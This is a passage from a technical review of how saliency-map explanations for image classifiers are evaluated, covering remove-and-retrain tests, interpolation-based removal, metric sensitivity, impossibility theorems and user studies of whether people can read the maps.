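The probability can fall because the removed pixels carried evidence, or because the network wasn't trained on images with holes. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large the second effect can be. When a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs were replaced with the average colour, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs with the same kind of holes reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there and the original network couldn't use it.

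Speckled maps are especially vulnerable to this problem because removing scattered pixels creates more false edges and destroys less information than removing the same number in a block. Suppose we turn four pixels black in a row of eight that all have brightness 0.8. If we choose every second pixel, the row has seven sharp jumps in brightness, and each black pixel still has an intact neighbour from which its original value can be guessed. If we choose the middle four, there are only two jumps, and the two innermost pixels have no intact neighbour.

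Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, measured the loss of information on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. They removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area, then trained a new network on the altered photographs. The table gives the new network's accuracy.

| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
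| Random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| Random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Without retraining, we expect scattered pixels to look good on the deletion test, because removing them ruins the image quickly, and bad on the insertion test, because adding them back rebuilds it slowly. The results in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) fit this pattern. The paper tested VGG-16 on 3,000 ImageNet photographs, with black as the reference.

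| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.210 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.339 | 0.075 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 |

Integrated Gradients is the best of the four methods on deletion and the worst on insertion, while Grad-CAM, which marks whole regions, is the worst on deletion and the best on insertion. Reporting only one column could therefore make either method look best. How scattered the marked pixels are may explain the opposite rankings, but the methods differ in other ways too, so the table doesn't prove it.

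### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy was a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). They replaced the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trained five new networks from scratch for each setting, and measured their accuracy on the altered test images. A good ranking should produce a large drop in accuracy. The table shows their results for Food-101, a collection of food photographs, on which the network reached 84.5% accuracy with intact images.

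| Ranking | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.7% | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 81.2% | 78.9% | 69.6% |
| Raw gradient | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 84.0% | 83.8% | 80.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 84.0% | 84.0% | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad, squared before averaging | 79.3% | 64.8% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 79.6% | 67.4% | 15.7% |

Removing the pixels that the raw gradient ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels did, and removing those ranked highest by ordinary SmoothGrad reduced it even less. Hooker and colleagues concluded that the basic methods were no better than a random ranking.

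Part of this result comes from how Hooker and colleagues sorted the pixels. They kept the sign of the gradient, so a pixel with a strongly negative derivative ranked last, even though the score is just as sensitive to it as to a pixel with an equally strong positive derivative. In a companion experiment, they kept the selected pixels instead of removing them. Networks trained on only the top 10% of the raw gradient's ranking reached 78.8% accuracy on Food-101, and networks trained on only the bottom 10% reached 78.4%. Both did better than networks trained on a random 10%, which reached about 68%. When they squared the gradient before sorting, which removes the sign, it did slightly better than a random ranking. A map of absolute gradients, the usual kind for photographs, therefore isn't worse than random on this test, but its advantage is small.

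### Why retraining answers a different question

Retraining on images with the marked pixels removed gets the network used to the holes, but it also produces a different network from the one the map was supposed to explain. If a classifier recognises gazelles only by their ears, deleting the ears should stop it from recognising them. A new network trained on gazelles without ears can learn to use the horns instead, so its accuracy may hardly fall, even though a map that marked the ears was right about the original network.

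Hooker and colleagues' own test on artificial data illustrates the difference. Each example had 16 features, computed as

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

The label depended on whether z was positive. Only four entries of the vector a were nonzero, so only four features contained z, but all of them contained the noise η. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, following what they regarded as the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones started to be removed.

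They took this as proof that retraining is needed. However, a linear model can use the 12 features to cancel the noise η in the other four, just as the suppressor pixel in an earlier section cancelled the effect of the lighting. Removing the 12 features would then disrupt the fitted model's predictions because the model depends on them. A retrained model can instead cancel η by comparing the four informative features with each other. The test without retraining therefore measures which features the existing model needs, while ROAR measures which ones any newly trained model could do without.

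Images contain so much repetition that accuracy after retraining often barely drops when the marked pixels are removed. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, retrained accuracy didn't drop for Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation until 70% of the pixels were removed. This is weak evidence against the maps, because the remaining pixels may hold the same information.

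### Blurring a map improves its score

A large accuracy drop in ROAR is also ambiguous. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad, which scored better, tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread over the image. They left the reason for the better scores to future work. Song and colleagues found that the shape of the removed areas alone explains much of the difference between methods. Across three datasets, a measure of the areas' fragmentation accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy.

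They then blurred finished maps, using either a Gaussian filter or a filter that gives each pixel the largest value in its neighbourhood. The filters don't use the image or the network, so they can't add information about the network, according to the data processing inequality from information theory. Yet the Gaussian filter improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the other in 74.

A saliency map can get a better score even when it contains less information about the network. Suppose an image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first. One network relies on the first pixel and another on the second, and each network's map correctly marks the pixel it relies on. Now replace both maps with one that always marks the first pixel. The new map no longer shows which network it came from, but it gets a better score because removing the first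 pixel always removes the information that determines the label.

Although blurring a gradient map adds no information, it might still make the map more useful by showing more clearly which region the network responds to. Song and colleagues' results don't rule this out, but they do show that Hooker and colleagues' random control, which removes scattered pixels, is too easy for methods that remove compact regions to beat. Those methods should have to beat a control that removes random blocks of similar shape.

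### Filling the holes from their neighbours

The holes left by the removed pixels can even reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that detects whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so the test removes it. A retrained network can still infer the side from the position of the hole, so the good map gets a bad score.

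To test how much class information real maps leak, researchers trained a network on only the black-and-white patterns of removed pixels from CIFAR-10 images. With patterns from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the holes hard to find. It estimates each missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

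missing pixel = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours)/6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)/12

When neighbouring pixels are missing too, their equations depend on each other, so ROAD solves them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their smoothness.

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the ranking of eight explanation methods depended heavily on the test procedure. With retraining, the rank correlation between removing the strongest pixels first and removing the weakest first was −0.01. Filling the pixels by interpolation raised it to 0.61. Interpolation also made the rankings with and without retraining similar, raising their correlation from 0.15 to 0.84 for strongest first and from 0.09 to 0.94 for weakest first. Rong and colleagues therefore skip retraining, which cuts the time for one method from about 65 minutes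 to 33 seconds and means the test uses the original network.

The raw gradient wasn't among the eight methods, and interpolation makes speckled maps harder to judge. If an isolated pixel has a brightness of 0.60 and its neighbours average 0.60, ROAD replaces it with 0.60 plus some noise, which removes almost nothing. A small drop is then poor evidence that the pixel doesn't matter. Compact regions lose much more of their content. This may be why Song and colleagues found that blurring also improved ROAD scores, in 76 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 78 of 81 with the other.

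### Fill value, patch size and choice of class

Later work confirms that which method scores best can depend on details of the procedure. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested maps for a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, and they removed patches in four ways. The table shows deletion scores for a random ranking and three methods. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights.

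| Ranking | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |

With black patches, all the methods score about the same as random removal. The black and white values were far outside the range of the scans, so any such patch probably disturbed the network. Attention masking makes the transformer ignore a patch instead of replacing the patch with a false value, and with it the methods' scores differ much more clearly from those of random removal.

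The choice of class matters just as much. Some methods explain a particular class, while others produce one map for the whole image. To compare them fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the class-specific maps over all three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, moving it from joint first to last among the eight methods compared, ahead of only the random ranking. Much of its advantage had come from being given the class to explain.

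They also list the size of the removed patches among the choices that can affect the result, but they didn't vary it. The study covers one model, which was right on only 57% of the test scans, and leaves out the raw gradient. Its rankings may not carry over to other models, but the dependence on fill value is a good reason to report results for several fill values.

### Maps tuned to the test

Some recent methods produce maps by optimising the test scores directly. Schinagl and colleagues train a second network to rank parts of an image in the order that gives the best deletion and insertion scores. They rank regions of varying size during training, partly to prevent single-pixel shortcuts.

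Zhang and McMillan show what can go wrong without such precautions. They searched for the masks that gave the highest insertion score and reached 0.729 on VGG-16 and 0.849 on ResNet-50, far above every other method. But the resulting maps were fragmented patches, and their deletion scores were the worst in the comparison.

To find out how the optimised maps worked, they took each intact photograph and switched off channels in a late layer one by one, always choosing the channel whose removal lowered the class probability most, until that probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off. Most methods kept 36% to 46% of their insertion score, while the optimised maps kept 79% on VGG-16 and 82% on ResNet-50. The pixels restored by the optimised maps were therefore producing the right class largely through features that the network hadn't needed for the original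 photograph.

The same optimisation could make five convolutional networks predict a requested class in 93% to 100% of cases even when the image was all black. Such an image contains nothing to restore, so the pattern of the mask alone was enough to produce the prediction.

Zhang and McMillan reduced the problem by blocking changes that would push the network's internal activations further from their values on the intact photograph. The strictest version of this method still had an insertion score of 0.512 on VGG-16, and it produced the requested class from a black image only 0.1% of the time. They acknowledge that their internal check has its own weakness, because switching off channels can put the network in an unnatural state. These results are a reason not to replace the raw gradient with another method merely because that method scores higher. They don't count directly against the raw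 gradient, because it isn't optimised for insertion.

### Which pixels are enough?

A related approach is to look for a small set of pixels that preserves the network's output, instead of ranking all of them. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, propose a method called SEAMS for this. It gives every pixel a mask value M between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the pixel stays:

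M = clip(α·u/mean(u), 0, 1)

SEAMS optimises the budget α and a positive number u for each pixel. Because it divides each u by the mean u, raising one pixel's u lowers the other pixels' mask values when the budget is fixed. If four pixels have u values of 7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mean is 2, and a budget of 0.25 gives them mask values of about 0.88, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03.

SEAMS fills the rest of the image with a mixture of blurred and heavily distorted copies of the same photograph. It minimises the squared difference between the network's outputs for this composite and for the original, plus a penalty on α that favours small masks. During the search it randomly crops, rotates and recolours the composite, so that the mask has to work for more than one arrangement of pixels.

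A SEAMS mask differs most clearly from the raw gradient when the score saturates. For the score min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), both derivatives are zero, but keeping either pixel alone preserves the full score. A SEAMS mask could therefore keep x1 and drop x2, or the reverse. The network can do without the mask's dark pixels as long as the kept pixels are present, but it may still use the dark ones in the full photograph.

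Trędowicz and colleagues report that the masks are stable across random starting points, so such ties may be uncommon in practice. They also found that different network designs often need different regions of the same image. But whether a region is "enough" always depends on what replaces the removed pixels, because a blurred copy keeps the rough layout of the scene. It would also be sensible to add Zhang and McMillan's internal checks, since SEAMS searches for a mask that produces the right output.

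### Planted cues

All these tests have to infer what the network relies on. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and found no agreed procedure and, in general, no known right answer to compare explanations with. Researchers can create a known right answer by planting a cue in the training data, as in the noise-patch and BlockMNIST experiments.

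Google PAIR trained cat-and-dog classifiers on data in which none, half or all of the cat photographs had a watermark. When all of them had one, the network learned to use the watermark, and most of the strongest pixels in its squared-gradient maps fell inside it. The maps were less clear for photographs without a watermark, and a few did not highlight the area where it would have been, even though its absence had probably caused the misclassification.

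The network trained with half the cats marked was harder to diagnose. For watermarked dogs that it misclassified as cats, most of the strongest pixels were still in the watermarked corner. For unmarked cats that it misclassified as dogs, very few maps highlighted the empty corner. Google PAIR conclude that saliency maps are poor at showing what is missing, but point out that this network had also learned about the animals. It may have misclassified some of those cats for reasons unrelated to the watermark, in which case the maps should not have highlighted the corner.

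A cue without a location of its own is harder to identify from a saliency map. Another of their classifiers relied on the animal's colour, and its maps highlighted the face and body. The maps were accurate, since the colour is there, but a viewer would probably conclude that the network had learned what cats look like.

Testing for a known watermark is also easier than finding an unknown one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues examined the harder case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). According to Google PAIR, maps from the raw gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation failed to help people detect certain cues they had no reason to suspect. One of the paper's measures compares maps from a network that uses the cue with maps from a normal network, on the same images. If the maps look alike, a viewer can't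 tell from them which network uses the cue, even if both maps highlight it.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues, introduced in an earlier section, show that complete and linear methods such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP cannot avoid the failures above when the task is to predict how the score behaves as one pixel changes within some range. The experiments alone don't rule out that a better method might avoid them.

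Suppose an image has a single pixel with brightness x = 0.8, and the baseline is black (x = 0). Network A has the score S = x. Network B's score rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 0.9 at x = 0.7, then falls with a slope of −1. Both scores are 0 at the baseline and 0.8 at the image, so by completeness the pixel's contribution is 0.8 in both networks. But brightening the pixel to 0.9 raises A's score to 0.9 and lowers B's to 0.7, so the contribution alone isn't enough to predict whether brightening the pixel will raise or lower the score.

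Someone who ignores the map and guesses "the score will rise" 70% of the time is right 70% of the time for networks like A and 30% of the time for networks like B. The two rates add up to 100%, whatever mix of answers the person chooses. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on a complete and linear map can guarantee a higher total over all the networks that an architecture can represent. Conversely, networks with different contributions can behave identically near the image.

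The proof requires that the baseline lie outside the range of changes in question and that the architecture can represent many piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks of reasonable size can. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the methods fail with significant probability on average over a family of simple polynomial models.

The theorems don't cover the raw gradient, because it isn't complete. In the example, the gradient is 1 for network A and −1 for network B, and it correctly predicts the effect of a small change in both. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that complete and linear methods are often less reliable than the raw gradient for questions of this kind. The gradient can still mislead about larger changes. For network B, darkening the pixel slightly raises the score, as the gradient predicts, but darkening it all the way to black lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.

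*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem is more fundamental than Bilodeau and colleagues' result suggests. It proves that scores for individual features can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and it also proves a positive result for scores assigned to whole groups. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so a score for a patch of the gazelle's ear may be reliable even when a score for one pixel in it isn't.

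## What do people learn from these maps?

The tests in the last two sections compare a map with the network it explains, without human viewers. But people use saliency maps to form beliefs about a network, and they can misread an accurate map. Researchers have studied this in three ways. Some ask people which maps they like. Others measure whether maps help people with a task, such as predicting the network's output. A few start with a network whose behaviour they know and check whether people can infer that behaviour from the maps.

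The results don't have to agree. Suppose a classifier recognises gazelles by the grass around them. Viewers would probably prefer a map with a crisp outline of the animal, but it would lead them to expect the classifier to recognise a gazelle on a road. A speckled map that is strongest on the grass would be less popular but more accurate. Someone could also predict this classifier's output quite well without learning anything from a map, by assuming that the classifier is usually right.

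### Which maps people prefer

Of the studies described here, only Bhusal and colleagues (2026) showed people raw gradient maps. The participants were 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision, and the images came from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each image had three maps, one from each of the differently trained networks described earlier. The students saw the maps in random order and didn't know which network produced each map.

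They rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and that they trusted the classification because of the map. At the end, they saw the three maps for one image side by side and picked the easiest to understand.

| Training | Enough information | Trust | Picked as easiest to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
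| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial, smoothed | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The students often called the ordinary network's maps "too noisy". They described the maps from plain adversarial training as sharper but incomplete. This is good evidence that people who know the field dislike speckle.

The ratings don't measure faithfulness, though, because each map explains a different network. Both maps may be accurate if the ordinary network responds to pixels all over the image and the smoothed network doesn't. The removal scores, which do test each map against its own network, hardly differed between the three networks on these two datasets.

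The students gave higher trust ratings when shown the smoothed network's maps, even though that network makes about twice as many mistakes as the ordinary one on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The smoothed network resists attacks far better, which is a reason to trust it, but the students were rating single classifications of ordinary images.

A second preference study compared maps made of regions instead of pixels. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) splits an image into connected light and dark shapes, some nested inside others, and estimates each shape's Shapley value by hiding many combinations of shapes behind grey. The study compared these maps with maps from Grad-CAM and two other region-based Shapley methods, ShapBPT and PartitionSHAP. None of the 43 participants saw a pixel-level gradient map.

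The participants saw the photograph, its correct label and all four maps, and chose the one or two that gave the "clearest and most accurate explanation". MorphoSHAP won 60.1% of the time, ShapBPT 24.6% and Grad-CAM 15.2%. But the participants could not judge accuracy, because nothing on the screen showed what the network had used.

Before choosing, participants had tried to identify the object in a photograph from only the part that one method ranked highest, with the rest masked. They picked from four classes or answered "not sure", and the visible area was the same size for every method. Participants did best with Grad-CAM, answering correctly 91.7% of the time, although far fewer people preferred it. They were right 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP, 85.6% with ShapBPT and 81.6% with PartitionSHAP. Prabhakaran and colleagues also claim that their maps put the least mental load on users,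 citing a median decision time of 6.78 seconds, but decision times did not differ significantly in their statistical test.

This task tests whether a person can recognise the object from the visible part, not whether the network used that part. Most people would recognise a gazelle from its head, even if the network had relied on the grass. A method that cut out the object without using the network would do very well. The comparison with an edge detector revealed the same problem.

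### Image or caption?

Testing whether people read a map correctly requires a network whose behaviour is known. To create such a case, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) used photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written at the bottom. In one training set, the caption always named the object. In the others, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct one with a probability that was fixed for each set and ranged up to 100%. The researchers trained four networks, each on a different version, and each could learn to use the photograph, the caption or both.

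To find out whether each network had learned to use the photograph or the caption, the researchers tested the networks on photographs without captions. If a network stayed accurate, it must have been able to rely on the photograph. By this measure, all four networks relied more on the photograph than on the caption to recognise cabs. For cucumbers, which one a network relied on more depended on how reliable the captions had been in training.

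Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then tried to work this out from saliency maps. The maps were made with Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, not the raw gradient, and covered two of the networks, the one trained with perfect captions and the one trained with entirely random captions. Each worker judged one network in six tasks, one for each combination of class and map type. In each task, the worker looked at four photographs with their maps, then rated how important the photograph and the caption were to the network, each on a 10-point scale.

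Workers who saw the maps correctly judged whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The 50 workers did six tasks each, making 300 judgements. Even if these were all independent, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points, so the result is indistinguishable from guessing. For cabs, workers who saw maps of the network trained with perfect captions wrongly thought the caption mattered more. Those who saw the other network's maps rated the two about equally.

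The workers didn't notice that they were doing badly. They said they were "very confident" about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one type of map conveyed the right answer, the other did not, so a user who checked both would have had to guess which to believe.

Viewers may have made these errors partly because a caption is smaller than an object. Suppose the caption covers 2,000 pixels with an average strength of 0.5, and the cab covers 20,000 pixels with an average strength of 0.1. The caption looks five times as bright, but its total strength is 1,000, while the cab's is 2,000. To compare the totals, a viewer has to add up faint values over a large area by eye. Letters also have sharp edges, which Integrated Gradients can copy from the image into the map. The paper didn't test either explanation.

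Testing a network without captions shows whether the photograph is enough, but not whether the network ignores the caption. If the score saturates, removing the caption could make no difference even if the caption is enough by itself. A test with captions alone would have helped rule this out. The experiment also doesn't show whether the maps were wrong or the workers misread them.

The paper uses the result to argue for its own method, TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept such as "stripes". TCAV's scores matched the networks' behaviour closely. But the researchers compared the scores with the right answer themselves instead of asking workers to interpret them, so we don't know whether people would have learned more from TCAV.

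### Predicting what the network will do

A person who understands a network should be able to predict its output on new images. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler et al., 2020) tested this ability in 64 participants with a technical background. The researchers used Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) maps because pilot participants preferred them to maps of larger patches. The network was a VGG-16 that detected 20 kinds of object, and the researchers deliberately left it imperfect.

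Each participant saw 14 new photographs and predicted whether the network would detect a cat (in half of them) or a horse (in the other half). For each new photograph, they could study 12 similar photographs with the network's results, which were six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these 12 examples. Nobody saw maps for the new photographs. Each correct prediction earned a bonus of 50 pence.

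Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference is less than one photograph in 14 and is only just statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.045). The maps didn't make participants more confident. Showing the network's scores for its top ten classes didn't significantly affect accuracy.

Participants' overall accuracy on the photographs that the network got wrong was 36.7% for misses and 46.9% for false alarms. The paper's conclusion gives 43.8% and 49.2%, apparently for only the participants who had maps. If so, we can work out the rest of the table, because the two groups were the same size and the 14 photographs contained six correct detections, four misses and four false alarms.

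| What the network did | With maps | Without maps |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the object | 80% | 79% |
| Missed the object | 43.8% | 30% |
| Detected an object that wasn't there | 49.2% | 45% |
| All 14 photographs | 60.7% | 55.1% |

The rounded figures are calculated, and they reproduce both overall averages. They suggest that nearly all of the benefit came from cases where the network was wrong, especially its misses. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against using their design to draw conclusions about types of error, because they didn't fully balance the order of the photographs and included no photographs in which the network correctly detected nothing.

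Even with maps, participants predicted fewer than half of the errors. One reason is that they overestimated the network's accuracy. Across all groups, they predicted it would be right on 67.3% of the photographs, but it was right on only 42.9%. The maps for earlier misses also didn't help much, because they usually highlighted very little.

The maps did change what participants paid attention to. When asked which features the network responded to, participants with maps mostly named parts a map can highlight, such as legs, ears and outlines. These made up 83.9% of the features they named, compared with 54.6% for participants without maps, who more often mentioned the background or the colours. This focus could be a disadvantage if the network's errors come from poor lighting or low contrast, which a map can't attribute to particular pixels.

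In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) asked participants for a more specific prediction. Participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and picked the one they thought the network would classify more confidently. Sixty students each answered ten such questions. One group had Grad-CAM heatmaps, another had maps from I-GOS, a method that uses integrated gradients to search for the regions that matter most, and the third had a diagram called a structured attention graph.

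The graph starts with up to three different parts of the photograph, each enough by itself to give the network at least 90% of its original confidence. It then shows how the confidence falls as patches are removed one by one. Students with the graphs got 8.6 of the ten questions right on average. Those with I-GOS maps got 5.4 and those with Grad-CAM heatmaps got 5.3, close to the 5 they would get by guessing. Students with either type of map were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

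The comparison favours the graphs because the questions were about the results of covering parts of the image, which the graphs display. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the matching parts of the graph, but a version without this feature still did significantly better than both kinds of map. A single map struggles with these questions because it gives each region only one value. If either the gazelle's head or its legs are enough for the network, the effect of covering one depends on whether the other is visible.

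### Judging whether a prediction is right

People also use maps to decide whether to accept a prediction. In *See What I Mean?* (2025), Labarta, Hoang and colleagues showed 455 Mechanical Turk workers 16 images with heatmaps and asked whether the network had classified each one correctly. Each worker saw maps from one method (LRP, Grad-CAM or LIME). LIME hides parts of an image and measures how the prediction changes.

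The workers were right 51.4% of the time, although their average confidence was 73%. If the published recall and specificity follow the usual definitions, the workers accepted about 70% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. As in the caption experiment eight years earlier, which used different maps and asked a different question, people were confident but did little better than chance. The study had no group without maps, so it doesn't show whether the maps helped a little, did nothing or made things worse.

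Its main purpose was to compare three colour scales, two common ones that run from blue to red and Cividis, which was designed for people with colour vision deficiency. Labarta and colleagues report that the colour scale made no significant difference to accuracy. However, their published tests compare people with and without visual impairments within each scale and don't compare the scales directly. With accuracy so close to chance, a modest effect of colour would also have been hard to detect.

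Colour was more clearly linked to how people felt about the task. The 78 workers who reported a visual impairment were less confident than the others and found the task harder, but they were about as accurate. Here too, people's experience of a map did not match how well they did with it. The confidence gap between the two groups was larger with Cividis than with one of the ordinary scales, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

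### When maps help

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies from 52 publications. The review included only studies that measured how well people did at a task, and left out those that only asked about preference or trust. Müller found that saliency maps can improve performance, but often have no effect and sometimes make it worse.

Much depends on the task. In some studies, people had to find out something about the network, for example by predicting its output or detecting a bias. In others, they had to classify the image themselves with the network's help. The maps helped less often in the second kind. They also tended to help in different situations:

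| Task | When maps usually helped |
|---|---|
| Finding out about the network | When the network's prediction was wrong |
| Classifying the image | When the network's prediction was right |

The first row fits the calculation for Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment, where nearly all the benefit came from the network's errors. A less encouraging explanation for the second row is that maps may just make people more willing to agree with the network. Suppose people accept 80% of a network's labels without maps and 90% with them, whether the labels are right or wrong. If the network is right on 90% of the images, people's accuracy rises from 74% to 82%. If it is right on half of them, their accuracy is 50% with or without maps. The same change in behaviour would look like a benefit in one study and no effect in the other, but people would not have learned to tell good predictions from bad ones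 in either case.

Müller cites evidence of such uncritical agreement with wrong predictions, including a study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021) in which maps had no effect on people's accuracy. Müller also cites Colin and colleagues (2022), who describe a limit of these maps: they show where in an image a network's evidence is, but not what that evidence is. If a map highlights a gazelle's ear, the network may be responding to the ear's shape, its colour or the texture of its fur. The same ambiguity arose with Google PAIR's colour-based classifier.

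A better map may not solve these problems, because the choice of explanation method and the way the maps were displayed had surprisingly little effect on performance. Automated scores, including tests of faithfulness, also usually did not match how well people did when they used the maps. A map that scores well on a removal test may therefore be no more useful to a person than one that scores poorly.

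### What the studies show about speckle

Bhusal and colleagues' students clearly disliked speckle, but none of the studies described here shows whether speckle makes people misread a map. To show this, an experiment would have to vary the speckle and keep everything else the same. Each of these studies varied something else:

| Study | Maps | What differed between the versions people saw |
|---|---|---|
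| Bhusal and colleagues | Raw gradient | The network |
| *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* | Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad | The method and the network |
| Alqaraawi and colleagues | LRP | Whether there was a map |
| Shitole and colleagues | I-GOS, Grad-CAM | The type of explanation |
| Labarta and colleagues | LRP, Grad-CAM, LIME | The method and the colour scale |
| Prabhakaran and colleagues | Grad-CAM and three region methods | The method |

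Labarta and colleagues come closest to testing a purely visual property, but they changed only the colours. They list contrast and sharpness among the properties they did not test.

The studies show that removing speckle isn't enough to make a map easy to read. SmoothGrad averages away much of the speckle, yet workers who saw SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps couldn't tell whether the photograph or the caption mattered more. Grad-CAM's heatmaps have almost no speckle, but students who used them to predict the effect of covering parts of an image did about as well as guessing. Raw gradient maps might have led to even worse results, but nobody tested them in these experiments.

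None of the tasks required people to judge individual pixels either. People compared a caption with a photograph, named the parts of an animal or chose between images with large areas covered. The results therefore don't show whether people can tell a dark pixel that matters from one that doesn't, and there is little reason to expect that they could with a raw map.

A direct test could use a network with a planted cue, such as the watermark in Google PAIR's experiment. Researchers could take one fairly clean map and add artificial grain at several strengths, so that every version contains the same information about the network. Comparing the network's raw gradient maps with its SmoothGrad maps wouldn't isolate the effect of speckle, because SmoothGrad also changes which of the network's responses the map shows. One group would see no map and another would see only grain. If people found the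 cue less often as the grain increased, the speckle itself would be the cause.

The test would need to be larger than the caption experiment. Researchers would need about 600 independent judgements for each version of the map to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 60% to 52% on a question with two answers. The test would also cover only the visual effect of speckle. In a real raw map, some of the speckle may reflect weak cues that the network uses, and a viewer who learned to ignore all of it would miss them.
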